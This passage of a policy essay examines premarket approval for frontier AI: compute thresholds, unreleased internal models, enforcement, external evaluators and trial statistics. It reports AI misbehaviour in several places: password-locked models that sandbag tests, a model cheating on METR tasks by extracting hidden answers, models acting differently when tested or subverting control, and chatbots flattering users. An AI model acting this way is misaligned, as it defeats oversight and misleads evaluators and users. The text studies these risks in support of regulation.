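Salvador would treat changes differently before and after approval. A company that fine-tunes its model while its application is pending would have to repeat a large sample of the tests. Once the model is in use, the company would have to tell the regulator when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a problem. The model would normally stay available, and the regulator and the company would repeat some of the tests if the change were large enough. They would also periodically retest approved models with the newest tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and the firms that deploy their models to document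 foreseeable modifications at the start.

These rules are better suited to a cooperative developer than to thousands of customers. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring the firms that deploy a model to get permission, since those firms often choose the safeguards. But they may lack the money, expertise and access to test the model properly. The maker of the hospital tool understands hospitals but cannot see inside the model, while the developer, who can, may not know that a hospital is using it.

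### A threshold that goes out of date

Computing power is still an attractive trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, an inspector can check it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It also limits the regulator's workload. No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Salvador published his design in August 2024.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. According to an estimate that Salvador cites, the amount needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. After *t* months, a developer needs only

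2^(−*t*/8)

of the original amount. After two years this is one-eighth, so an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.25 × 10²⁵. A new model with the same dangerous ability would then fall well below the threshold and need no permission.

Computing also becomes cheaper, with the amount per dollar doubling about every 24 months. Together, the two trends reduce the cost of a given ability to

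2^(−*t*/8) × 2^(−*t*/24) = 2^(−*t*/6)

of its original level, so the cost halves every six months. This fits a forecast by Paul Scharre, also cited by Salvador, that matching a model at the threshold would cost over 150 million dollars in 2024, about 1 million by 2028 and less than 100,000 before 2030.

If the regulator keeps the threshold fixed, it will miss a growing number of dangerous models, while the falling price of computing brings more companies above it. If it lowers the threshold to keep up with gains in efficiency, it will eventually have to supervise anyone who owns a few data-centre chips, which cost about 30,000 dollars each in 2024. If it raises the threshold to keep its work manageable, it will miss even more of the dangerous models.

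Salvador suggests several tiers, with simple reporting for smaller projects and full approval for the largest. He would also let the regulator change the thresholds and consider a company's record and the novelty of its design. This would be better than one fixed threshold, but the regulator still wouldn't know in advance which small, efficient models are dangerous. He counts this among the problems that need much more work before approval could work.

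### Models that never leave the company

The FDA's power over a drug company depends on the company wanting to market the drug. An AI company can profit from a model without selling it, for example by using it to write software or to do research on the next model. *Safe before sale* places the approval point just before wide release, so the developer's engineers could use the model for months without approval, although the regulator would have received notice of the training run.

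Suppose a company has a model far more powerful than any it sells, and its own tests show the model is hard to control. The company might decide that releasing the model is too risky and keep it for its own engineers. Under a law that covers only release, the company would not need permission to do this.

A law that requires approval only for release could encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, and a stricter test would give them more reason to do so. An unreleased model can still bring some commercial benefit, and outsiders learn little about it. Someone could also steal it, or it could escape its developers' control.

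Salvador avoids part of this problem by treating internal use as a kind of deployment that needs its own approval. The requirements could be lighter in some respects. For example, a model that only trusted employees use may need less testing for social bias. Requiring permission to train also means the regulator knows about a model before anyone uses it.

### Finding unreported training

Some developers might simply not apply. Salvador thinks secret training is one of the easier problems to solve, because a frontier model requires a large data centre and a great deal of money. He relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which told owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report their location and capacity. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in

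10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days. A developer could therefore stay below the reporting line by using a cluster one-tenth as large for about four months. (It would take longer in practice, since chips never run at their theoretical maximum.) But even the smaller cluster would need roughly 10,000 of the leading chips of 2024, which would cost about 300 million dollars. It would be hard to buy so many secretly if anyone was keeping track of sales.

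The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, so an approval law would need to restore or replace it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a registry of advanced chips, which usually carry unique numbers already. The owner would update the entry whenever a chip changed hands. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also have to verify large customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Otherwise a developer could split one training run between two providers and stay below the threshold at both. Salvador also wants the government and chip designers to develop chips that can report how their owners use them.

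The chip industry is concentrated enough to make some of this plausible. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most companies producing high-quality AI chips are in the United States or allied countries, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacturing. Building the same system with older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times as much. Still, all these methods work best for very large training runs, and they will become less useful as developers learn to build capable systems with less computing power.

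It is much harder to check what a company does with the model afterwards. A company could copy the model at the end of a supervised training run and quietly give it to its engineers. It could also submit one model for testing and deploy another. Researchers have shown that developers can "password-lock" a model, so that it performs like a weaker one until someone enters the password. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million diesel vehicles, installing software that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It then gave regulators misleading technical explanations. Regulators learned the truth in 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and told them.

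For this reason, Salvador wants legal protection and rewards for employees who report violations. He also argues that AI companies, like drug companies, will seldom risk cheating a regulator whose approval they will soon need again. This seems right for ordinary commercial products, but it is less convincing for a company that believes its secret model will put it permanently ahead. Salvador also expects the temptation to cheat to grow as AI becomes more valuable.

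Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful about enforcement in general. They describe regulators who see only some of a laboratory's tests, examine the original model but never the modified one, or do not know that the laboratory exists. They think enforcement could become easier if high costs leave only a few developers, but that there may be too many small laboratories to watch if training becomes cheap. They think experience and better institutions might overcome these obstacles.

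### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and change. Salvador would require separate approval for releasing one, and the tests would include fine-tuning, because the public will be able to fine-tune the model too. A safeguard that can be removed with $200 of training would count for very little. A model approved as an online service could therefore still be refused approval for release as a download.

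The regulator has few good options after a model is released. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, to restrict or remove dangerous ones. This would slow their spread but not affect private copies. In medicine, doctors control much of what happens to a drug after its approval, and patients can sue them. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI has only the beginnings of such institutions, and that people who download a model are unlikely to have anything like a compliance department.

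Requiring approval for uses of AI would still cover some open-weight models. A hospital that wanted to use one to sort patients would have to apply, whoever had trained it, but a person who wanted help with a weapon could use one without applying.

### Developers in other countries

A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, and Congress could require the same of a foreign AI company. This would protect American customers from unapproved products, but it would not protect Americans from a model that foreign developers published or that criminals abroad used against them. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think common rules between countries are far more important for AI than for medicines. They also expect that lenient countries might attract laboratories and data centres, and that some developers outside the system might have state support.

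Drug regulation offers some evidence against a race to the bottom. European countries once had looser standards than the United States. They accepted cheaper trials that measured fewer effects, and they let companies submit summaries instead of full data. According to Carpenter and Ezell, Europe then moved towards the American approach, and many observers now think its rules are stricter than the American ones. But the change took a long time. A bad drug also mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, which gives that country a strong reason to improve. That reason may be weaker for AI, because much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other countries.

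Llerena proposes a global system with tiers of risk, so that minor applications would escape heavy regulation. He argues that every government has an interest in preventing uncontrollable AI, wherever developers build it, and that companies will accept costly safety measures more readily if their competitors must do the same.

A more modest option is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's approvals. A developer whose model had passed review in Britain could then sell it in Japan without a second review. Medicine has partial versions of this. American and European regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories but make their own decisions about the drugs. Since 2024, Britain's regulator has been able to use some foreign assessments, but it still makes the final decision.

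For AI, mutual recognition would avoid duplicate testing and help small countries that cannot hire enough experts. But developers might apply to the most lenient regulator, exposing every other country to its mistakes. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a possible safeguard in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would certify countries whose oversight met a common standard. Certified countries could then refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips.

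Carpenter and Ezell, who cite this work, agree that effective approval needs some shared minimum rules. But they worry that if the rules were identical everywhere, governments could not learn from one another's experiments.

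## What evidence could show that a catastrophe is unlikely

Reviewers of a frontier model will need an application file, whichever country they work in. A drug company's file consists largely of trial results, while an AI developer's would probably contain tests of dangerous abilities, tests of behaviour, a safety case, a description of security, and a stated limit of acceptable risk. Developers already produce versions of most of these voluntarily, but it is unclear whether any such file could show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

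### What the file would contain

Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model could do if its user, or the model itself, tried to cause harm. Testers might check whether it can break into a computer network, guide a beginner through making a virus, or carry out AI research without help. If a model fails at one of these tasks even when experts try hard to get it to succeed, they have good reason to think it won't cause the corresponding disaster. But sometimes a model fails because the testers didn't try hard enough. In remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. Better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

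Even a careful test may not produce a usable number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, usually estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. That seems sensible, but a drug reviewer given three estimates this far apart would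 normally ask for another study.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people or evades restrictions. They matter most once a model is capable of serious harm, because safety then depends partly on the model not attempting it. Good results are hard to interpret, since a model may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved.

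A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that could outline one. Apollo, a laboratory that studies deceptive models, is asking whether OpenAI's training encourages a model to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so when employees use it, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. A developer would need a reassuring answer to each. If nobody could detect the reasoning, a record of no known attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers can find this kind of weakness more easily in a structured argument than in separate test reports.

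In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's written case about the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a second case, about the danger of models automating AI research. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to change the public version and planned to review the changes. This resembles the exchange between the FDA and a drug company, except that METR could not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model.

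The rest of the file depends on the security section. A safety case for an online service normally assumes that the developer controls the model and can monitor its use. That assumption fails if someone steals a copy. The developer would therefore have to explain who can access the model's parameters and what happened when hired experts tried to steal them.

The last part is the limit of acceptable risk, without which "acceptably safe" could mean almost anything. The limit might be a probability, but AI companies have generally preferred thresholds of ability. OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, for example, defines a "Critical" level of AI self-improvement, which METR believed Sol did not reach. A threshold like this is easier to test than a probability, but someone still has to decide that models below it are safe enough, and OpenAI wrote this one itself. Under an approval law, the regulator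 would have to set the limit, or at least agree to it, before testing began, because otherwise a developer could choose a limit that its model happened to meet.

### Who would run the tests

Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA checks the results. The same arrangement would be practical for AI, because the developer has the computers and understands the model best, but the developer also has the strongest interest in a favorable result. A government body such as Britain's AI Safety Institute has no product to sell and can use classified knowledge about weapons, but it needs the developers' cooperation unless a law gives it access. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States, Japan and Canada have founded similar institutes.

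Developers can also invite outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says their job is to confirm the developer's safety claims or add to the evidence for them, and to catch what the developer has overlooked. METR tested Sol under such an arrangement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report examined the risks from AI agents inside the companies, which a test before public release would miss.

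In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. They work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. According to EconoTimes, it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides which information falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so the company wants outsiders to study it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

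Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government, and there are far more of them. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures showing that American agencies employed over 60,000 of them in 2022.

Evaluators who rely on voluntary access may not be able to publish all the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. A regulator could read all the evidence, as the FDA reads drug companies' trade secrets,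 though the public would still see only part of it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of a single agreement.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
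|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a second study, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, a handful of models, no payment |
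| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing directly from this pilot about those models, which a law covering only release would also miss. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publish a list of the access it requested and did not get.

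In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but thinks the program falls well short of Altman's promise. An approval law could settle most of these disputes by making evaluators' access a condition of applying for approval.

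### Why drug statistics do not carry over

Even with complete access, evaluators would face a statistical problem. Drug reviewers estimate the risk of a known side effect by counting how many patients suffer it. AI has no similar method based on large samples and well-defined risks, which Carpenter and Ezell think is perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA-style system.

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and see no failures. If each run has the same probability *p* of failing, and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

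(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find a 95 percent upper bound on *p*, we look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 patients take a drug in a Phase III trial and none suffers liver failure, the researchers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is three divided by the number of patients. This may be good enough for a useful drug, especially as doctors will report rarer problems later.

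To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need three million runs without a failure. (A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million.) If people then used the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still allow

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day.

Testers would need three billion runs without a failure to show that there would be fewer than one failure a day. It would be tolerable for a system to give out a thousand bad recipes a day, but not for it to give sound advice on making a pandemic virus that often.

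A developer can run millions of automated tests, which no drug company could do with patients. But a person, or more likely another model, has to judge each answer and will sometimes judge wrongly. The tests must also be independent, and three million slightly different versions of one question are closer to a single test than to three million. They must also resemble real use. Ordinary users may come across a dangerous phrasing once in a million attempts, but an attacker who finds it can repeat it every time and post it online. For deliberate misuse, the effort a determined person needs to break the safeguards is therefore more informative than the average failure rate.

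### Events that can happen only once

Testers can count failures that society survives, but they cannot measure a failure rate for human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it. The fact that earlier models did not cause extinction is weak evidence about a more capable one. Even if a regulator treated 300 earlier models as fair trials of the next one, the rule of three would only put the risk below about 1 percent. Most people would want a much lower figure before accepting a risk to everyone's life.

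A short record without accidents is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Huw Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. By the rule of three, 24 successes were compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 8, so the record could not show which group was right. Engineers understood how cold affected the seals that later failed, and so had warned about them.

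Reviewers of AI can study the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. To cause a pandemic with a model's help, a person would have to want to do it, get useful instructions, obtain materials, make the virus and release it. The sequence can't be more probable than its least probable step. A developer that showed its model gave beginners no useful help in the laboratory would have a good argument that beginners are unlikely to cause a pandemic with the model's help, without having to observe any pandemics. The argument would not cover experts or other routes to the same disaster.

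Medicine has a partial equivalent in the surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result people care about. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of tumour growth, which researchers can measure long before they know whether a cancer drug prolongs life. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but they can't make the same check for a surrogate of human extinction.

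### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a clinical trial of catastrophic misuse, examined one such step. Its 153 participants from the Boston area were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory work. The study tested whether AI would help them learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

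An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 participants to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. After four hours of training in using AI, everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

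The main measure was how many people completed all three of these tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

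Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models did not turn large numbers of novices into virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people finished in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

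The result also applies to a particular set of models, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was already writing risk reports about Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. A regulator could get more relevant results by requiring an eight-week laboratory trial of every model, but the developer might have a better model ready before anyone had analysed the results. The published trial also did not cover trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice, or the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

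An IRB approved the study. A separate board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. IRBs normally don't consider those risks.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough

People who worry about extinction often argue that the burden of proof should depend on what is at stake. In Price's version, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is worse, and a hospital investigates many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack. For a risk to everyone alive, Price thinks that we should need extremely little evidence to take a warning seriously and extremely strong evidence to dismiss it.

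Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought that talk of existential risk distracted people from present harms, encouraged investment in AI firms and weakened the case for regulating them. Price replied that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and that the editors had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss warnings from leading AI researchers. The editors' concern about distraction is reasonable. Their claim about regulation looks less convincing now, since people who fear extinction are among the main supporters of premarket approval.

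Price also suggests a number. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and he assumes roughly three serious accidents a year, which comes to about one in 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at that limit would be

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800.

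Price does not say whether the limit would apply to one model, one year or the whole technology. If it applied to each model and companies released a thousand models, the total risk could reach about 1 in 10,000. Nobody could check compliance by sampling, because the rule of three would require 30 million releases without an extinction.

One objection is that the probabilities in this argument are only opinions. Price answers that the same was true of *Challenger*, and that rough expert judgements are all we have when a decision is unavoidable. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses matter, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price concedes that the point is reasonable and says we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI at present, because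 the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

Carpenter and Ezell are less confident that probabilities can show that a catastrophe is unlikely. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who described uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The uncertainty about AI may be worse, because nobody can be sure that the list is complete. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Financial regulators made a similar mistake before 2008, when they tested whether institutions could survive a crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. Experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, known as red teaming, are also likely to look for dangers they have already thought of.

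The two arguments are compatible. Price gives a good reason for a regulator to investigate even a danger that seems remote. But if the regulator then used an expert's estimate to check whether the risk was below a limit of 1 in 10 million, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which was the size of the disagreement at NASA.

### Deciding without a sample

Some proponents of approval would make the developer provide positive proof of safety anyway. At present, the most convincing proof is that a model lacks the abilities a catastrophe would require. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and eventually the developer has to argue that a dangerous model is under control or would not try to cause harm. Evidence about how the model works might help, much as the FDA now accepts a well-understood biological mechanism in support of a single trial. Goodfire's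 research at OpenAI is an attempt to get such evidence. But in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell could say only that it was an open question whether such methods would produce valuable insights about large models.

If a developer can't prove that a catastrophe is unlikely, the regulator can refuse approval, which might amount to a long ban on the most capable models. Carpenter and Ezell warn against going straight from imagining the end of the world to imposing the most restrictive response, and think a regulator should also consider how people would react as a disaster developed.

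A regulator could also approve a model in stages, first for a few employees, then for a limited group of customers, then more widely. Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks. The staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had not detected, so OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

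The rule of three shows what small steps can achieve. After *n* uses without a certain kind of failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the regulator then allows *k* times as many uses, the expected number of failures in the next stage is at most about

3/*n* × *kn* = 3*k*.

With tenfold steps, this means no more than about 30 failures before the regulator can reconsider, however large the stage is. Doubling the number of uses each time would reduce the figure to 6 but take more stages. (The calculation assumes that the developer does not change the model and that new users resemble the old ones, which criminals may not.)

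Approving AI in steps is a reasonable way to learn from failures that people can notice and repair. It doesn't work for a catastrophe that gives no warning, since even one failure would be too many. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from experience, but they accept that the worst outcomes may leave society in conditions that are hard to escape. Before approving the first step, a regulator would still have to decide whether the developer had given good enough reasons to rule out such an outcome.

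## Trials of how AI affects the people who use it

Statistics are useless for a one-off catastrophe but work much better for everyday harm to users, which is where AI most resembles a medicine. A popular chatbot has many users who return to it day after day, much as patients keep taking a pill. Researchers can use questionnaires to measure these users' loneliness or political opinions, and compare them with people given a different chatbot or none.

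Supporters of testing want to know about several possible effects. Some users may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, feeling that they need it and suffering without it. A chatbot might also reinforce a user's delusions or encourage self-harm, and flattery could make both problems worse if the chatbot agrees with dangerous ideas. Chatbots might change people's political views without their noticing, or leave them less able to write, program or diagnose an illness on their own.

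A change of opinion can appear within minutes, but a doctor might take years to lose a skill. Suicide attempts are especially hard to study because they are rare. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for three months and none attempts suicide, researchers can be 95% confident only that the rate over that period is below about 3 in 1,000 (the "rule of three"). At that rate, 300,000 of 100 million users would attempt suicide. Some of them would have done so without the chatbot, so researchers would also need a very large comparison group.

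Lawsuits provide some information about the rare cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Even if every allegation is true, a collection of cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate or lowers it by helping other people through a crisis, and a court can decide whether OpenAI broke the law without settling that question.

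### A plan borrowed from driverless cars

In 2017 David Danks and Alex John London, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that regulators approve autonomous systems in stages, as the FDA does with drugs. Rea explains in *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* that a car would start in simulation, move to real roads with a trained human "co-pilot", and then operate under monitoring, with permits that became less restrictive as it met its goals.

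London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three stages of testing for self-driving cars. In early testing, the developer uses simulations and controlled sites to find the conditions in which the car fails. In transitional testing, the car drives on real roads, at first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. London and Danks discount claims such as two million miles without an accident, because these reveal little about the situations the car has met. In confirmatory testing, the developer measures how reliable the car is in uncontrolled conditions. Trained engineers supervise it at first and log every intervention.

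The regulator would approve the car only for the conditions in which it had met the required standard. If a delivery truck had passed its tests on a few fixed routes from an airport, the company would have to test it again before using it to deliver throughout the city, even with the same hardware and software. Similarly, a chatbot approved for helping with homework would need new tests before its developer could sell it as a companion.

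London and Danks also discuss the ethical objection that other drivers on the road have not agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas volunteers in a drug trial give informed consent. They accept this as a legitimate concern, but reply that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that it is better to have a regulator who can stop the experiment when it goes wrong. This is a good argument for supervision, but the other drivers still have not consented. A chatbot trial has less of this problem, since most of the risk falls on users, who can agree to it.

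### A trial for a companion chatbot

Consider an invented companion chatbot that remembers its users, talks to them in a warm voice and aims to make them less lonely. A staged trial might look like this, though the numbers are only illustrative:

| Stage | Participants | What the researchers look for | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Language models playing thousands of people, some of them suicidal or delusional | Flattery, agreement with delusions, encouragement of self-harm | Dangerous replies that the developer cannot prevent |
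| Supervised group | 50 adults for two weeks, with clinicians reading the conversations | Distress and other problems that the simulated users did not reveal | Serious harm that the chatbot probably helped to cause |
| Randomised trial | 1,000 adults for six months | Loneliness, dependence, time spent with other people | Clearly more serious harm in the chatbot group |
| Limited release | 100,000 customers for a year | Rarer harms, and trouble among heavy users | More reports of harm than the agreed limit |

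Testing a chatbot on simulated users costs little, and its bad advice harms no one. But a language model playing a lonely person does not become lonelier, so researchers can use this stage to find bad replies but not to learn how months of conversation affect someone.

The comparison group determines what the randomised trial measures. If the other participants get no chatbot, the trial tests whether the companion is better than nothing. If they get an ordinary assistant, it tests the effect of the companion's memory and warmth. Some people assigned to have no chatbot will probably use another company's anyway. The researchers should still compare everyone by the group they were originally assigned to, because people who follow the rules may differ from those who don't.

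The researchers also need to choose one main outcome before they begin. If they measured 20 outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, they would still expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the company could advertise that one.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let *d* be the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people vary). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

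16/*d*² people.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is fairly small, therefore requires 16/0.04 = 400 people in each group. If the researchers also measure everyone's loneliness at the start, they need fewer, because most of the variation at the end comes from how lonely people already were. When the correlation between the two measurements is *r*, the number falls to

16(1 − *r*²)/*d*².

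With *r* = 0.8, this comes to 144 people in each group. A thousand participants would be plenty, even if many dropped out, but far too few to study suicide.

An ethics committee would have to approve the plan before the second stage. Participants should know that they might become dependent on the chatbot and that clinicians may read very private conversations. They should also know what will happen to their chatbot companion after the trial. Someone who has grown attached to it over six months may be distressed when the trial ends, so the researchers need a plan for ending it gently. For minors, the committee would normally want a parent's permission as well.

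The committee would probably want to exclude people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis. This would protect them during the trial, but researchers would then learn little about the people the chatbot is most likely to harm. One compromise would be to study them separately, with much closer clinical supervision, after the chatbot had proved reasonably safe for others.

The plan should also include stopping rules. An independent board could compare serious harms in the two groups on fixed dates. It should require stronger evidence to stop the trial at the early checks, since a board that looks often enough will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. A clinician would also have to be on call, because a participant who mentions a suicide plan needs help before the board's next meeting.

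### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers have already run most of such a trial in a simpler form. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, an IRB-approved joint study by MIT and OpenAI. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed in whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

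On average, participants finished slightly less lonely than they had started, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the change of season as other possible explanations.

The comparisons between groups are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned. Participants given either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those given text, after adjusting for how long they used it. But the difference in loneliness was at most about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but a little less dependent on the chatbot. A regulator would have to decide whether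 loneliness or dependence mattered more.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. However, the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start helps, but cannot rule out other causes, such as a breakup in the second week.

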